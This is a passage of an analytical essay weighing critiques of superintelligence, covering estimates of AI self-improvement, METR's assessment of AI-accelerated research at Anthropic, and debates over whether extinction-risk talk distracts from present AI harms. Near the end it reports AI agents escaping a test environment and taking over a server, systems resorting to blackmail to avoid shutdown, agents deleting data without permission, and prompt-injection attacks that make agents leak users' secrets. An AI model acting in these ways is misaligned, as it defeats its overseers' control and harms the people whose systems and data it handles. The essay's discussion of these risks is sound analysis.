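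Even with a low r, progress could be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling after AI fully automates AI research takes a month. With r at 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would become about thirty times better in under a year before slowing down. They think this roughly matches the yearly progress of leading AI systems in early 2025, including the gains from more and better hardware. So even if Leufer is right that friction prevents an explosion, he could be wrong that improvements will "happen gradually", at least in that year.

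### Estimates of r and the limits on computing power

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson cite estimates by Epoch AI of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The image recognition figure is the most relevant to modern AI, but its likely range is 0.8 to 2.4. For algorithms in general, they calculate a rough r of 4, because the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. After adding improvements not included in these figures, they put r for AI software at about 1 to 4.

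All of these numbers come from decades in which researchers had more computing power every year. The simple model leaves out researchers' need for computers to test their ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that past estimates may credit researchers with gains that came partly from bigger computers, which would make r look too high. For example, the transformer, the design behind LLMs, brings large gains in models trained with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains in others, so it would have seemed much less important if computing power had not grown.

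If hardware is fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, the same range as in the table. That range includes both Chollet's linear progress and a full explosion. They put the chance of an explosion from software alone at between 30% and 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research and people don't intervene.

Whether AI can rapidly improve itself depends a lot on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined this with data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 and got opposite answers from two models. In the baseline model, research labour and computing power are good substitutes, so adding many more AI researchers could keep progress accelerating. The other model accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the most advanced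 systems, and in that model adding researchers does little without more computing power.

Developers have ways around a shortage of computing power. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Training time is another obstacle, but it may only cause delay. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first new system takes two months to train and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into 20 months. For that to happen, developers would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, and r would still have to stay above 1.

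*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence on r, the returns to research effort, inconclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of general ability. Leufer discusses superintelligence alongside alien overlords, but 20% is rather high for something comparably far-fetched, even though the median researcher thought explosive growth unlikely.

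### METR's evidence from Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their main estimate, which is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

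Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up.

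The result is less certain than that interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up, which is the claim that matters most for Good's argument.

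In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research labour a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come from larger training runs as well as better software, so software progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so speeding it up two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

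If these numbers are even roughly right, Chollet was wrong that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. By his account, progress should have barely changed when AI multiplied the researchers' labour, but it appears to have doubled. Getting only twice the progress from ten times the labour does imply a lot of friction, but Cotra assumed part of that friction in her calculation, so her result is not independent evidence for it.

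A doubling also doesn't show that r is greater than 1. That would require progress to keep accelerating without more computing power or people, and Anthropic was still adding both. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that period. But *From AGI to ASI* warns that the loop could also fizzle out, for instance because developers can't evaluate new systems well enough or fast enough. Faster chip production would take physical work that software can't speed up at will.

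### Fast research and slow adoption

Faster research at an AI company may not bring equally fast change to the rest of the economy. An AI company is one of the easiest places to use AI, because much of the work happens on computers, staff can quickly test whether a change has helped, and the people who build the tools also use them. A hospital that adopts the same model has to connect it to patient records, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. In addition, METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far it extends to messier work.

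The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this kind of friction into a general theory in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came much later, after they had redesigned their factories around electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread like earlier technologies, not because they think it unimportant.

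Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the friction argument is better than the one Leufer took from Chollet. Chollet argues that friction slows AI research itself, and METR's findings count against at least part of this claim. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the friction arises between an invention and its use, which METR did not measure. Their comparison with electricity may still fail, because an electric motor could not redesign a factory, while a capable enough AI system might do much of the reorganising itself.

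But slow adoption does little to support Leufer's claim about timing. Bostrom defines superintelligence by what it can do, so a company could build a superintelligent system before most hospitals adopted earlier AI models.

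## Whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms

Talk of superintelligence could do damage today, no matter when superintelligence arrives, by drawing attention away from the harms of AI systems already in use. Leufer makes this complaint only briefly in the AI Myths essay. He doesn't mind science fiction about machines enslaving humanity, but he objects when people present such speculation misleadingly or dismiss the dangers of existing AI as short-term issues that matter little beside the risk of extinction. He doesn't say how often this happens, or whether anyone has lost legal protection or money because of it.

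In his August 2020 post for Access Now, he gives examples of the harms he has in mind, including facial recognition in public places, apps that claim to detect gender, and systems that claim to "predict criminality". He also describes a court case from São Paulo, where ViaQuatro, which runs one of the city's metro lines, had installed cameras with software that supposedly predicted passengers' emotions, ages and genders. Idec, a Brazilian consumer protection institute, sued to stop the company from processing passengers' biometric data for advertising without their knowledge or consent.

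In an expert opinion that it summarises in *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020), Access Now told the court that emotion detection lacks a scientific basis and that automated gender recognition harms trans and non-binary people. In May 2021 a judge ordered ViaQuatro not to capture passengers' images, sound or other personal data without their consent, according to Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo*. ViaQuatro lost its appeal in May 2023, and the court raised the damages from R$100,000 to R$500,000.

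If Access Now was right, the software harmed people even though it couldn't do what its makers claimed. Anyone who ranks AI dangers by how capable the systems are would put this software near the bottom. That is a good reason to consider dangers other than superintelligence, but it doesn't show that regulators or the public are neglecting them.

### Stronger claims after ChatGPT

Access Now made stronger statements after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. In *What you need to know about generative AI and human rights*, a Q&A from May 2023, it wrote that generative AI systems were "not even close" to superintelligent and that there was "no danger of them seizing power and eliminating humanity". It wanted people to pay attention instead to employers who use AI to watch their workers, welfare agencies whose software wrongly labels people as fraudsters, poor machine translation that puts refugees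 at risk, and AI that makes discriminatory policing worse. Its reassurance was about the systems of 2023 and was reasonable, since GPT-4 was not going to seize power.

The claim was much broader by September 2024. In *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance*, Access Now accuses organisations aligned with effective altruism of distracting the public from real harms. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has funded much of the research on extinction risk. Access Now also writes that "fear-mongering over science fiction risks that will never materialize" is draining regulators' energy.

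Leufer's profile lists both texts, but Access Now writes as "we" in both, and the first refers to Leufer in the third person, so they are better read as the organisation's position than as his own.

"Never" is a much stronger claim than Leufer made in his 2020 essay, where he conceded that nobody can definitively refute speculation about superintelligence. Someone could hold both views by arguing that superintelligence may come but will be harmless, but Access Now doesn't argue this. AI had also become more capable since 2020, which was a reason to be less certain.

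The word "myth" also matters to the distraction claim. Any time regulators spend on a risk that will never materialise is wasted. But if there is some real chance of it, the risk deserves some attention, and a critic has to show that it gets too much. That takes evidence about what the public worries about, what lawmakers and donors do, and whether the AI industry gains.

### Public attention

The best evidence on public attention comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.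 The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between the groups' readings.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The p-values in brackets are corrected for the number of tests, and values below 0.05 usually count as significant.

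| Rating of immediate harms | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If the headlines distracted people, their effects on concern about immediate harms should be negative. Only one effect is negative, and it falls just short of statistical significance and disappeared in the third study, which had more participants. The only clearly significant effect is in the opposite direction, since people in the first study who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm too. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

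The experiments are seriously limited, though, because a rating scale doesn't make people choose between problems. A person can rate two problems as equally grave and still have time to read about only one of them. Reading five headlines is also very different from following months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction. The result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it doesn't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

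*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites real-world evidence that another writer collected in 2023, when extinction risk suddenly became a common news topic. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or increased, and organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding.

These trends are weak evidence because ChatGPT had just made people more interested in all AI topics. Interest in present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that Britain's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. They think we should expect this of an international meeting, just as climate summits prioritise global warming over habitat loss. That may explain the emphasis, but present harms still got less attention there than extinction did.

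### Laws and money

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of whether regulators have been distracted, because Access Now followed it closely. In late May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks later, the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that Access Now called a "victory for fundamental rights", although it objected that the bans on surveillance did not protect migrants at the borders. If talk of extinction was distracting lawmakers from present harms, the effect should have been visible then.

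Parliament then negotiated with the member states' governments. In September 2023 Access Now and its partners accused Big Tech of lobbying for a loophole in the rules on which systems count as high-risk. In October they urged Parliament to hold firm on policing, migration and national security. By March 2024 Access Now was calling the resulting Act "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement".

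So Access Now had already named the people it held responsible, none of whom were effective altruists. Even in the September 2024 post, it complains about the exemptions for police and migration authorities and then about industry lobbying before it turns to effective altruism. Police forces that want to use facial recognition would presumably want an exemption even if nobody had heard of superintelligence. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published a similar explanation, which attributes such exemptions partly to national security concerns and partly to a feeling that widespread use of AI is inevitable. Forecasts of superintelligence might contribute to that feeling, but this effect would be much less direct than the one Access Now describes.

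The Act deals with many present harms. It bans systems that score people on their behaviour or predict whether an individual will commit a crime, and it bans emotion recognition at work and in schools. A company that copied ViaQuatro's metro platform cameras in Europe might escape the emotion recognition ban, because a platform is neither a workplace nor a school. A further ban, on AI-generated sexual images made without consent, takes effect in December 2026. But lawmakers may also remove protections. In February 2026, Access Now and others asked them to reject a proposal to delete one of the Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems.

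American policymakers have also addressed present harms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models after signing several on deepfakes and other present problems.

Access Now has a stronger case about who enforces the rules. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reports that many officials in the safety unit of the EU's AI Office have links to effective altruism. He writes that their focus on catastrophes has growing influence over how the Act is applied. His article is a comment piece, and we cannot infer what officials decided from their links to a movement. But an office with limited staff has to choose which risks to ask companies about first, and those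 choices are much harder for outsiders to see than a vote in Parliament.

AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights organisation, focuses on money in making the case that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms. In its September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp point out that the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. They add that one of the funder's fellowships placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

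This shows that people worried about extinction have money and access, but not that they took either from anyone else. Effective altruists might otherwise have spent the $336 million on malaria nets. Organisations that work on present harms also kept raising money. For example, the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. But foundations take months to arrange grants, so those made in 2023 can't rule out a later shift in funding.

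Müller and Spielkamp's more interesting argument is about those of these funders who are longtermists, meaning they think the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. If a trillion people could live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, which would outweigh any wrongful arrest or lost welfare payment. Müller and Spielkamp argue that anyone who sets priorities this way will always rank present harms below the risk of extinction.

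Even if we count only people now alive, a one in a hundred chance that AI kills everyone amounts to about eighty million expected deaths. Müller and Spielkamp reply that such probabilities are only experts' personal judgements about something without precedent, and that benefits to other people cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Their point about rights is a real alternative to adding up lives, but their point about probabilities returns to the question of how likely the danger is.

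### Whether the industry benefits

Access Now also argues that the focus on speculative risks suits companies that want to avoid strong regulation. Müller and Spielkamp explain why it might. A company loses nothing by worrying about extinction if AI stays under control, and if control fails, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, companies can present their safety research as proof that they act responsibly.

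That argument overlooks what companies could lose from rules meant to prevent catastrophe. Newsom vetoed the California bill partly because he thought it could burden the state's AI companies. Executives have also made the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserve our full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A company accused of making discriminatory products might prefer to talk about extinction, but one that fears limits on its largest models has reason to talk about present harms instead.

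Swoboda and colleagues reject the related idea that talk of extinction inflates investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. One of the colleagues, Risto Uuk, is hardly neutral, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that emphasis on future risks could cause some distraction. They give the example of removing biased or toxic material from training data, which would help with present harms but might do little to prevent extinction.

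### Human rights advocates disagree

Not all critics of AI who work on human rights share Access Now's certainty. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, but object to making AGI the sole focus. They accept that future people matter, and they think work on accountability now and research on long-term safety could in principle inform each other. Their position is close to Leufer's in 2020, when he objected to people who treat present dangers as minor, but he did not rule out future dangers.

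In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity". Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* that he gave two examples of AI that is too powerful: systems that break out of the environments where companies test them, and systems that resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a supposedly controlled environment and gained full access to a server belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software.

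In the same speech, Türk criticised companies for exploiting people's data and called for attention to AI's effects on jobs, democracy and the environment. His fear evidently did not distract him from these other concerns. Two years earlier, Access Now had asked governments to give his office more money and support for its work on technology. His fear therefore weakens Access Now's suggestion that concern about extinction belongs to a utilitarian movement at odds with human rights, although it is not strong evidence that the risk is real, since he is not an AI researcher.

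### Leufer's work in 2025 and 2026

Leufer and Access Now have recently had to deal with systems far more useful than the ones he described in 2020. TU Delft's *Destabilize AI Seminar* (2025) announced a December lecture in which Leufer would ask what a digital rights organisation should do when ChatGPT, Claude or another general-purpose chatbot is blocked. Access Now campaigns against internet shutdowns, so consistency might require it to oppose these blocks too, but many of the academic critics he works with want to resist or even abolish such systems. The question is difficult only if human rights defenders and other people at risk get something valuable from chatbots, and it would not have come up for the brittle, single-purpose tools in the essay.

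The following February, Access Now published *Artificial Insecurity*, a three-part series on the security of LLMs. The first part describes how AI agents with access to someone's messages, files and passwords can leak them if an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email. In the second part, Vlad and Leufer (2026) call LLMs "fancy auto-complete programs" and cite research suggesting that LLM errors are technically inevitable. They write that we should be surprised when LLMs don't make mistakes. This view is hard to reconcile with an agent that can carry out a series of commands on someone's computer, and even harder to reconcile with the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced later in 2026.

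The third part is about agents that delete data or alter systems without permission. Access Now recommends "hard brakes" against irreversible changes, and systems that interrupt themselves to ask for human advice when the stakes are high. People who worry about losing control of superintelligence want much the same safeguards. Work on the present harm could also help with the future one, and the two sides are not competing for regulators' time on this issue.

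The most serious present harm this work addresses is the use of AI in war. The *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which Access Now and Amnesty International wrote in June 2026, calls on states to stop using AI tools, including LLMs, to select military targets. It was signed by 137 organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, and 165 individuals. The statement cites reports that Anthropic's Claude had a supporting role in US and Israeli attacks on Iran, in which the two countries reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets within 48 hours. Much remains unclear about what Claude did, but the signatories say their concerns go beyond malfunctions. They fear commanders will approve targets so quickly that human review becomes a formality.

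Access Now's main technical objection in São Paulo was that the software could not do what its makers promised. Access Now still calls the data unreliable and biased in the warfare statement, but it also worries about systems that work well enough to speed up killing. This present harm gets worse as AI becomes more capable, so anyone trying to prevent it has a reason to care how fast AI is improving.

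Leufer also belongs to the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, but he does not appear to have publicly revisited the essay or its argument about AGI. The nearest thing to an update is in the last part of *Artificial Insecurity*, where Access Now acknowledges the "truly remarkable capabilities" of the latest models. It suggests treating LLMs as a normal technology "rather than a step toward superintelligence". Its reasons concern companies' incentives, surveillance and dependence on a few suppliers. These are good reasons to regulate LLMs, but they aren't evidence about whether LLMs are a step toward superintelligence.
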